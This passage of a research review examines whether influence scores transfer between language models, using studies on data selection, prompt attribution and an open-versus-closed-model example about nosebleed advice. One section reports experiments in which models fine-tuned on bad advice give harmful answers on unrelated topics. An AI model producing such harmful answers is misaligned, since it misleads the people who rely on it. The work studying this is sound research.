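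Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, observed a similar separation when they compressed a small classifier by approximating its weight matrices with fewer numbers. Under light compression, its loss stayed fairly stable while its TracIn rankings deteriorated much faster. They therefore designed a compression method that prioritizes the parts of each matrix that most affect the gradients, and trained the compressed model to match the original model's gradients as well as its outputs. A 1.5-billion-parameter proxy made from Qwen3-4B in this way chose better fine-tuning data for Qwen3-4B than the ready-made Qwen3-1.7B did. Building such a proxy requires the original model's weights, so the method can save computation only for developers who have access to them.

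### Why untrained networks give informative scores

Zhang and colleagues found that influence functions and TracIn, like TRAK, gave informative scores on untrained networks, though their predictions were weaker. The scores also helped to find deliberately mislabeled images.

The gradient dot product shows where this information comes from. For a network that chooses between two classes, let f be the output before conversion to a probability, p the predicted probability of the second class, and y the label, 0 or 1. The gradient of the loss is (p − y)∇f, so the dot product for two examples is

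(p₁ − y₁)(p₂ − y₂) × (∇f₁ · ∇f₂)

Before training, p is typically close to 0.5, so the first two factors multiply to about 0.25 if the labels match and −0.25 if they differ. The last factor measures how similarly the network's design treats the two images. A similar image gets a high score if it has the same label and a low score if it has the other label. The network has learned nothing yet, but similar images with matching labels do tend to help each other in almost any network.

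Part of a trained proxy's success may come from this information. If so, a good LDS does not show that the proxy learned from the data in the way the target did. An untrained network with the same architecture would be a useful baseline for every proxy, since only an improvement over the untrained network's LDS can come from training.

Zhang and colleagues ran a related test with a pretrained GPT-2. Scores computed before fine-tuning on Wikipedia passages had an LDS of 0.182, compared with 0.161 for scores computed afterwards. They then fine-tuned on only the 60 per cent of passages with the highest scores. The passages selected with the earlier scores worked about as well as those selected with the later ones, and both sets worked better than a random selection.

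*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a different result for instruction data, which consists of requests and suitable responses. Models trained on data selected using Llama-2-7B with no preliminary fine-tuning averaged 46.2 points over three tests, barely above the 46.0 for random data. When Llama-2-7B was first fine-tuned on a random 5 per cent of the instruction data and then used for selection, the average rose to 49.3.

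The formula explains little of this difference. Xia and colleagues had to use plain gradients for the original model because they lacked its optimiser state, but plain gradients did almost as well as their full method once the model had trained on the instructions. The task is a more likely explanation. GPT-2 kept predicting ordinary text, as in pretraining, whereas Llama had to learn a new format. Xia and colleagues infer from their results that gradients change substantially at the start of instruction tuning.

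### Choosing instruction data for other models

Xia and colleagues used LESS, their version of TracIn, with Llama-2-7B to choose 5 per cent of about 270,000 instruction examples for each of three tests, then trained two other models on the chosen examples. The tests were MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects; TydiQA, which has questions about passages in nine languages; and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The test scores are averages over three seeds.

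| Model trained | Test | Random data | Chosen by Llama-2-7B | Chosen by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 53.4 | 54.6 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | TydiQA | 53.0 | 57.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | BBH | 47.0 | 49.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 60.0 | 60.6 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B | TydiQA | 56.9 | 61.7 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-7B | BBH | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 |

Data selected with Llama-2-7B beat random data in all six comparisons, by an average of 2.6 points, compared with 2.1 points for data selected with each model's own scores. The 0.5-point difference is too small to mean much, since some results varied by more than 2 points between seeds, but there is no sign here that selecting data for a model requires that model's own scores.

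The method worked less well when Pythia models were used to choose the data. Data chosen with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia raised the 12-billion-parameter model's TydiQA score to 32.6, from 14.9 with random data. Data chosen with the 14-million-parameter Pythia raised it only to 17.7, and did not improve the 6.9-billion-parameter model's score. When Xia and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on data chosen with three Pythia models, it scored 48.7, 53.0 and 51.7, compared with 52.7 for random data. These tests used a single seed. Xia and colleagues conclude that transfer can be unpredictable, particularly between models that differ greatly in ability.

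They show that transfer should succeed if the gradient dot products between examples are roughly equal in the two models. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The selected examples only need to help the second model more than average, and the dot products of other examples can differ between the models.

### Harmful advice in eleven models

A language model trained on bad advice about one subject can start giving harmful answers about others, which is called emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same examples cause this in different models. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B and ten models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families on three sets of 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education. They then measured how often each model gave harmful answers to 44 questions,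 as judged by another language model.

Paulo and colleagues computed influence scores for each model, removed a fifth of the examples and retrained. Every filtering experiment used 12 runs that combined different initial weights and data orders. After training on all the career advice, OLMo gave harmful answers about 45 per cent of the time. Removing the examples with the highest scores lowered the rate to about 40 per cent, and removing those with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55 per cent. Removing random examples barely changed the rate. The gap between removing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring examples, here about 15 percentage points, measures how well the scores predict the model's response. Every other model showed a gap in the same direction when they filtered the data with that model's own scores.

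Scores from another model usually produced a smaller gap than the target's own scores, whether the target was OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B, but they still had some predictive value. Scores from a model in the same family had no clear advantage, and the best borrowed scores sometimes came from another family. This does not fit well with a rule that a proxy should come from the target's family, though all of these models are transformers and so are more alike than a ResNet and a simple fully connected network.

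Some of the transfer may come from how harmful the advice is, which doesn't depend on the model that trains on it. To test this, Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples with WildGuard, a separate classifier of harmful text. Removing the career advice that WildGuard rated least harmful raised OLMo's rate only to about 47 per cent, and for most models the gap was smaller than with the model's own influence scores. Harmfulness therefore explains only part of what the scores predict.

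The study also reports how well scores from different seeds of the same model agree, a measure of reliability that most comparisons between models omit. Those correlations were 0.75 to 0.85. Correlations between different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on the car advice, and some were negative on the other two sets. If each model's reliability is 0.8, Spearman's correction raises the range for cars only to 0.38 to 0.75. Differences between seeds are therefore too small to account for the disagreement between these models.

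Two features of the design may exaggerate the differences between models. All the seeds of a model started from the same pretrained weights, so agreement between two separately pretrained models of identical design might be below 0.75. Paulo and colleagues also scored each model's examples against answers that model had generated, so the scores for different models measured influence on different texts.

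### Better transfer in one direction

Scores often transferred better in one direction between two models than in the other. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, scores from the 14-billion-parameter model transferred best to the 7-billion-parameter model, but recovered only about half the gap. Scores from the 7-billion-parameter model transferred best to the 3-billion-parameter model. Larger source models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

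A correlation between two sets of scores is the same in both directions, so it cannot reveal this. Suppose the actual effects of the examples on models A and B have a correlation of 0.6. A's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the effects on A, while B's have one of only 0.5 with the effects on B, and the errors are independent of everything else. The correlations are then:

| Scores from | Effects on A | Effects on B |
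|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The correlation between A's scores and B's would be only 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27. A's scores are much more useful for B than B's are for A, simply because they are more accurate. They even predict the effects on B slightly better than B's own scores do. Something like this may explain why data chosen with Llama-2-7B was sometimes better for Llama-2-13B than data chosen with the larger model itself.

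The size of the filtering gap also depends on how strongly the target reacts to bad advice. A small gap can mean that the borrowed scores are poor or that no selection would have changed the target much, so the right comparison is with the gap obtained using the target's own scores.

### Rewriting examples instead of removing them

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* tested transfer with a different intervention. The target behaviour was declining to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. The paper fine-tuned four models on 64,000 examples from a general instruction collection, ranked the examples by influence on this behaviour, and took the 1,600 highest-ranked and the 1,600 lowest-ranked.

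Deleting these examples or doubling their weight did not reliably work better than doing the same to random examples, and sometimes moved the behaviour in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses worked much better. Replacing each selected response with a statement that the model could not answer made the models decline more often, and replacing it with a promise to comply made them decline less often.

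| Model | No rewriting | Random examples rewritten to decline | Highest-ranked rewritten to decline | Lowest-ranked rewritten to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The percentages are the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined when its own ranking was used to choose which examples to rewrite. The experimenters then used the ranking from OLMo2-1B, the smallest model, to choose examples for the other three. The effect was sometimes weaker and sometimes stronger than with each model's own ranking, but it was generally much stronger than the effect of rewriting random examples.

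OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5 per cent of their 1,600 highest-ranked examples and 49.5 per cent of their lowest-ranked, compared with 2.5 per cent expected by chance. Some effects went in the opposite direction in Gemma3-4B than in the other models. Between 12 and 16 per cent of its lowest-ranked examples were among the highest-ranked in each of the other models.

Such disagreement matters less for rewriting than for removal, because rewriting replaces the old response, whatever its effect was. Examples from both ends of the ranking tended to resemble unanswerable questions, as measured by the model's internal activations. The transfer result therefore suggests that the same questions are useful for teaching this behaviour to different models. It is not evidence that the original responses had the same influence on each model, since deletion, a more direct test of that influence, failed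 even with the target model's own scores.

It is unclear why removal worked for the harmful advice but failed here. Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of a dataset in which every example gave bad advice, while the 1,600 examples removed here were 2.5 per cent of a varied dataset. Removing 5 per cent also failed. Deletion may work only when the removed examples make up much of the data that teaches the behaviour.

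### How weak scores can choose good data

A proxy model's scores can be almost useless for judging single examples and still work for selecting data, because errors average out over a large selection. Suppose the scores have a correlation of only 0.05 with the actual effects on the target model, both follow a normal distribution, and effects add up. The top 5 per cent of a normal distribution averages 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so the examples with the top 5 per cent of scores have an average effect of 0.05 × 2.06, or about 0.10 standard deviations above the mean.

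For a selection of 13,000 examples, about the size used in LESS, the total advantage is roughly 1,340 standard deviations of a single example's effect. The total for a random selection of that size typically varies by √13,000, or about 114, of these standard deviations, so the proxy's selection is almost certain to beat a random one. However, each selected example has only about a 54 per cent chance of being more helpful than average, compared with 50 per cent for an example drawn at random.

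The calculation overestimates the total benefit when the selected examples repeat one another, a limitation Xia and colleagues acknowledge in their method. Redundancy can also make two different selections equally good, for example when each contains enough examples of the same skill.

In all these experiments, the researchers had all the candidate examples. They tested transfer only in fine-tuning, except with the image and music networks. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so the seed has less effect. In *MathaMAGICal*, where the models trained from scratch, scores from different seeds agreed far less than they did for the harmful advice. The two studies used different scoring methods, so the starting point may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that scores would transfer as well for a document that a model saw once during pretraining.

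## What an open model's scores can show about a closed model

Someone without access to a closed model can compute influence scores on an open one and infer that the same documents influenced both. This inference depends on four premises.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | What an outsider cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| The scores identify documents that shaped the open model | Retraining the open model without them | Large open models, which cost too much to retrain |
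| The same documents would affect the closed model in a similar way | Retraining other models without them | How the closed model would respond to their removal |
| The closed model's training data contained these documents or close equivalents | Disclosures by the developer, and passages that the model reproduces word for word | The full list of documents and the number of copies of each |
| Later training did not override the effect | Open models with public checkpoints from before and after later training | What the developer did after pretraining |

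All four premises have to hold. Suppose an outsider estimates a 70 per cent chance that the scores are right about a document, a 30 per cent chance that the document would then have the same effect in the closed model, an 80 per cent chance that the closed model's data contained it, and a 70 per cent chance that its effect survived later training. The chance that all four hold is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 12 per cent, although three of them are individually likely.

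### Whether the document shaped the open model

An outsider with enough computing power can test this premise directly by retraining the open model without the top-ranked documents. Experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues support the premise on average, but rankings also miss relevant documents. Sindlinger and colleagues note that when Ruis and colleagues looked at the 500 most influential documents for a fact, they found ones that supported it in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases, so a document's absence from the top of a ranking is weak evidence that it did not matter.

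A document may also resemble a model's response without being its source. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) continued pretraining several language models on a corpus called FakeWiki, then tried to trace the models' responses to their source documents. They conclude that a sound test must separate documents that support an answer from those that only share its topic or wording. Even a document that supports the answer may not be where the model learned it.

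Retraining a large open model costs too much for most outsiders, so the evidence on how stable influence scores are comes from small models and from fine-tuning. Anyone who trusts a 7-billion-parameter model's scores because of experiments with GPT-2 is already generalizing from one model to another, before drawing any conclusions about a closed model.

### Agreement on answers and on reasons

Distillation barely improved influence scores borrowed from another model, and a mismatch of architecture made them less accurate. Choosing an open model because its answers are similar to a closed model's may therefore help little, although an outsider can usually see only the closed model's outputs.

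Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, studied a related problem involving parts of the prompt instead of training data. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They ran five on their own hardware and reached the other six through interfaces that return only the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Three of those six were closed (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite), and the other three were large Llama models.

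Their main test used 3,270 questions from BoolQ, each with a passage that bears on the answer. For a prompt x, they measured how strongly a model favoured "true" over "false" by the log-odds:

ℓ(x) = log P(true | x) − log P(false | x)

They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in ℓ, which they call the sentence's attribution. A large change means the model's answer depended on that sentence. For every pair of models, they calculated the squared Pearson correlation, r², between the two sets of log-odds and between the two sets of attributions.

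The median r² over the 55 pairs was 0.72 for the log-odds and 0.45 for the attributions. For pairs of one open and one hosted model, the medians were 0.67 and 0.40. The models therefore seemed to agree on the answers much better than on the reasons. But the difference shrank, and then reversed, when Chlenski and colleagues compared only questions with the same correct answer:

| Questions | r² for log-odds | r² for attributions | Pairs with higher r² for log-odds |
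|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 | 19 of 55 |
| Both models right, any answer | 0.88 | 0.59 | 55 of 55 |
| Both models right, answer is "true" | 0.21 | 0.56 | 3 of 55 |
| Both models right, answer is "false" | 0.20 | 0.51 | 2 of 55 |

The reversal has a statistical cause. Suppose two models each have log-odds of +10 on every question whose answer is "true" and −10 on every question whose answer is "false", plus independent random variation with a variance of 9. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, their log-odds have a correlation of 100/109, and r² is 0.84. Among questions with the same answer, r² is zero, so the 0.84 comes entirely from both models answering correctly. An attribution is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so the shared +10 or −10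 cancels and cannot inflate the agreement.

When both models are right, their attributions agree more closely than their confidence does. Even so, an r² of 0.56 means that one model's attributions do not explain 44 per cent of the variation in the other's.

Noise accounts for little of the disagreement between models. Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five more times, and the repeat runs agreed closely enough to put the highest possible r² at 0.91 or more for every pair of models. To estimate how much two models could agree without responding to what a sentence says, they also shuffled the attributions among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts where the models had given the same answers. The r² was then 0.175. Few studies of influence scores report either an upper limit or a baseline of this kind.

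Agreement was lower for smaller parts of the prompt. The median r² for attributions fell to 0.17 when single words were deleted. The fall was just as large among the open models, whose outputs were identical on every repeat, so measurement noise cannot have caused it.

Models with similar outputs could also respond differently to a new instruction. On ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had an r² of 0.84 for their log-odds under ten alternative system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a user's question). The r² for the changes in log-odds that those prompts caused was only 0.10.

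### When the open model's reasons can be trusted

An open model can explain a closed one well on some prompts, even if the average over all prompts doesn't show it. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in a passage had the largest effect on GPT-4o's answer. They ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence. In the top third, Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most important sentence 82 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent by chance and 63 per cent for picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question. In the remaining prompts, the two models agreed 47 per cent of the time. The pattern held for all six hosted models.

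The prompts on which Qwen was most confident did not have a higher rate of matching sentences for any hosted model. The method worked mainly for questions that Qwen answered "true", because a single sentence in the passage often states such an answer, while a "false" answer may depend on what the passage leaves out.

An open model's scores poorly predicted which sentence mattered most to a closed model's wrong answer, unless the open model gave the same wrong answer. Within the top third of prompts, the most important sentences for Qwen and a hosted model matched 66 to 80 per cent of the time when both gave the same wrong answer, and 40 to 49 per cent of the time when only the hosted model was wrong.

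None of these figures estimates how well influence scores would transfer. Deleting a document from the training data changes the weights and the effect of every later training step, whereas deleting a sentence from a prompt does not change the weights. Two models can rely on the same sentence in a passage even if they learned to use such sentences from different documents.

The testing method carries over from open models to closed ones. An outsider should measure agreement on the explanation she intends to use, within groups that have the same answer or contain the same kind of text. She can still use agreement on outputs as a first screen. Across the 55 pairs, agreement on log-odds and agreement on attributions had a rank correlation of 0.94, so pairs that agreed more on one usually agreed more on the other. Even this screen is impossible for some closed models. Chlenski and colleagues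 had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their interfaces don't provide probabilities.

### What the closed model's training data contained

Zhang and colleagues assume that the outsider has the full dataset, and treat finding out whether a document was in it as a separate task, called membership inference. They expect legislation to bring more disclosure, and note that the European Union's AI Act of 2024 asks providers of general-purpose models to publish detailed summaries of their training data. A summary may show that a developer collected a website, but is less likely to show whether a particular page survived filtering or how many copies remained. If a closed model reproduces a long and distinctive passage word for word, its data almost certainly contained that passage, but failure to reproduce it is only weak evidence that the passage was absent.

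Some of a closed model's data may be absent from every public corpus, such as licensed archives, users' conversations or text that the developer generated. An outsider cannot use an open model to score documents they do not have. If the source of a closed model's behaviour is private, the highest-ranked public document may be unrelated to it, and the outsider could not tell this from the scores. Public corpora also differ in which facts a model can learn from them. Sindlinger and colleagues first looked for facts in 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. The two parts of a fact appeared together more than ten times for only 601 of the 7,731 facts in their test, and their model answered 3.6 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 10.1 per cent for the original GPT-2 medium. They had to train another model on Wikipedia.

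Even if both models trained on the document, its influence on each also depends on the rest of the training data, which differed. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, calculated how far scores can move when the training distribution shifts. Their method replaces each score with an interval meant to contain the score under every distribution within a chosen distance of the actual one. If the intervals of two examples do not overlap, no shift of that size should reverse their order, and the pair counts as certified.

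They applied this to a version of TRAK that scores a training example z for a query q as

φ(q)ᵀ Q⁻¹ φ(z)

where φ is the gradient of the network's output and Q measures how much these gradients vary in each direction across the training data. The inverse magnifies directions with little variation. Suppose the variance is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the query has a value of 1 in both. Moving a training example by 0.1 changes its score by 0.1 in the first direction, but by 10 in the second. Ordinary distance treats the two moves as equal, so the intervals must allow for the larger change. In the experiment, they became so wide that they certified no pairs at all.

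Li and colleagues therefore divide each move by the standard deviation in its direction. In the example, the harmless move then has length 0.1 and the disruptive one has length 1. With this measure, they certified 68.7 per cent of pairs. Part of the gain comes from the new definition of distance, which puts many disruptive moves outside the chosen limit but doesn't make the scores immune to them. The intervals also widen for queries unlike the training data, so an outsider who asks about a rare topic can see that the scores are less certain.

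The certificates do not cover differences between training seeds. Li and colleagues trained only the last layer of an image network, which has 5,130 weights, and kept the pretrained features fixed. Training such a layer is a convex problem, so the seed has little effect on the result. They acknowledge that in a full network a small shift in the data can lead training to a different minimum, which their kind of approximation cannot predict. An outsider also could not use a certificate for a closed model without knowing how far the closed model's data are from the open model's.

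### What later training may have changed

After pretraining, developers usually train a commercial model further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. A small amount of this training can change a model's behaviour a lot. Paulo and colleagues found that training a model on 5 per cent of a set of bad advice, about 300 examples, made it give harmful answers roughly as often as training on the full set did.

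Later training can also create the behaviour that an outsider wants to explain. When Chlenski and colleagues tested Qwen models before instruction training, the typical log-odds for "true" and "false" questions stayed near zero at every size. After instruction training, the log-odds for the two kinds of question separated, and the gap was wider in larger models. Ranking pretraining documents could not fully explain such behaviour, although the later training may have drawn on knowledge from those documents.

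Other measurements suggest that later training leaves much of a model intact. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares models by attention, the weights that control how much each token contributes to the processing of others. Agreement averaged 0.97 between a model and its instruction-trained version, 0.82 between Pythia models that differed only in seed, and 0.76 between models with different developers, data and tokenizers. The seed comparison used longer documents, so its figure is not strictly comparable with the others. Attention is also a poor guide to causes. In the experiments by Chlenski and colleagues, average attention agreed closely across the open models (r² = 0.90), but an open model's attention explained only about 0.2 per cent of the variation in another model's attributions.

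Outsiders can compare an open model's checkpoints from before and after post-training to see when the behaviour appears. If it appears only afterwards, the instruction data are a more likely source than the pretraining documents. They cannot repeat this comparison on the closed model, which may also change while they study it through an interface. GPT-4o's attributions, for example, had a correlation of 0.95 between repeat runs but only 0.89 with a run about two months earlier.

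### A page about nosebleeds

Suppose a first-aid instructor notices that an open model and a closed one both tell people with a nosebleed to tilt their heads back, which first-aid courses now advise against. She scores the open model's training documents for their influence on this answer, and an old page from a hobby website scores highest.

The strongest claim she could make is that this page caused the closed model's answer. That requires all four premises to hold for one document, and the claim could be false even then. If hundreds of other pages give the same advice, removing this one would probably not change the answer. Another page might also top the open model's ranking if that model were retrained with a new seed. Establishing the claim would require training the closed model with and without the page, which only its developer can do.

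Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports their claim. If 12 methods ranked documents independently, and each had a 1 per cent chance of putting a particular irrelevant page in its top 1 per cent, the chance that at least one did so would be about 11 per cent. The instructor can guard against this by naming her method before she computes any scores and reporting the results of every method she tries.

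A more modest claim is that outdated first-aid pages contributed to the closed model's answer. The model was almost certainly trained on such pages, because any large web collection would contain them. Later training evidently did not remove the old advice, since the model still gives it, but could have introduced it. The instructor would still need evidence that this kind of text has the same effect in different models. That would mean retraining several open models without the outdated pages, using several seeds for each, and comparing them with models retrained without an equal amount of current first-aid text. Researchers have found agreement between models on the kinds of text that score highly, which makes a shared effect plausible, but a page can also rank highly just because it is about nosebleeds.

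She could make an even weaker claim, that outdated first-aid pages are worth testing as a source. This requires only that high-scoring kinds of text affect the answer more often than randomly chosen ones, and that somebody can run the test. Suppose 10 of 200 kinds of text affect the answer. Testing 20 at random would find one of them on average, and testing the 20 highest-ranked would find three if the scores tripled the success rate. The other 17 tests would find no effect, but they wouldn't lead anyone to blame the wrong website.

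The instructor may be able to run one such test on the closed model itself. Zhang and colleagues note that many commercial interfaces let users fine-tune a model on their own data. She could fine-tune one copy on outdated pages and another on current ones, then compare their answers with the original's. A difference would show that such pages can change this model's answers now, but not that they did so during its original training, when the model was in a different state.

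### Treating an open model as if it were closed

Outsiders can measure how reliable these inferences are by treating an open model as if it were closed and predicting how it will respond to retraining. Paulo and colleagues came closest when they filtered one model's fine-tuning data with another model's scores. A fuller check would cover pretraining data, combine several models' scores, and predict the size of each effect before retraining.

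Researchers could train five families of small language models on the same public data, with three seeds for each. They would choose 20 groups of documents, such as whole books or all the outdated pages on a subject, because detecting the effect of one document would take too many runs. They would then hide one family and compute influence scores with the other four, averaging over seeds and families. To convert the scores into changes in the model's answers, they could set the scale by retraining the four visible families without each group.

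After recording their predictions, they would retrain the hidden family, leaving out one group at a time and using the same three seeds as before. They would then repeat the check with each of the other families hidden. For each seed, they would do one full run and 20 runs that each leave out one group, so checking all five families would take 5 × 3 × 21 = 315 training runs.

The result could be a relative error, summed over the groups:

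E = Σ (predicted change − measured change)² / Σ (measured change)²

A value of 0 means perfect prediction, and 1 means the scores did no better than predicting no change. Variation between seeds adds noise to both sums, which can be subtracted using the repeated runs. If the sums are 8 and 10 and noise accounts for 2 of each, the error is 6/8, or 0.75, instead of 0.8.

The researchers should calculate the same error for the hidden family's own scores, to show how much accuracy is lost by using another family's scores instead. Scores from an untrained network and from a keyword search would show how much of the accuracy comes from the architecture or the text alone. The researchers should also measure the changes on questions not used to compute the scores. Paulo and colleagues found that scores from half of their questions predicted the results on the full set about as well as scores from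 all of them.

An optimist would reply that the check replaces an assumption with a measured error. The open families differ in design and developer, so predicting one family's scores from the others resembles an outsider's task of predicting a closed model's scores. Researchers can also make the check harder by hiding the largest model or by training the hidden family on a different mixture of data. If the error stays low as the hidden models differ more from the rest, researchers can reasonably expect a similar error for a closed model that differs slightly more.

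Results from open models may not carry over to a closed model, which may be far larger, with private data and much more later training. Developers of open models often share datasets and methods, so their models may resemble one another. The check also trains every model on known data, so it does not test whether the closed model trained on the documents. It tests the effect of later training only if the researchers include that stage in their runs.

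Even without these differences, five families would provide only a weak guarantee. If the closed model were like a sixth family drawn from the same population, its error would have roughly a one in six chance of exceeding the worst of the other five. Reducing that chance to one in 20 would take 19 families. The check is therefore most informative when it fails, because if the models cannot predict one another, there is little reason to trust any of them as a guide to a closed model. A success would justify the instructor's claim that outdated pages are worth testing, and would support the claim that they contributed. It would be only weak evidence for a claim about a single page, because the check removes pages in groups.

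### What a developer or an auditor could settle

The developer can search the training data for the page, count its copies and check whether a filter removed it. If the developer kept checkpoints, it can find out whether the model started giving the outdated advice during pretraining or afterwards. It can also compute influence scores on the closed model itself, instead of relying on an open model's scores, and test them by repeating a short stretch of training with and without the outdated pages.

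Even the developer cannot yet compute exact scores for a long run, and estimating a page's expected influence on models trained in the same way would require many complete runs. The developer could instead train small models on its real data. This would remove the doubt about which documents were used, but the scores might still not carry over to the full-size model.

An auditor with limited access could use a search tool to check whether the page was in the training data without seeing the rest, and could compare answers from a few saved checkpoints to find when the behaviour began. The search should come first because it takes little work. If the data contain neither the page nor a copy of it, the page did not cause the closed model's answer, and there is no need to compute an influence score.
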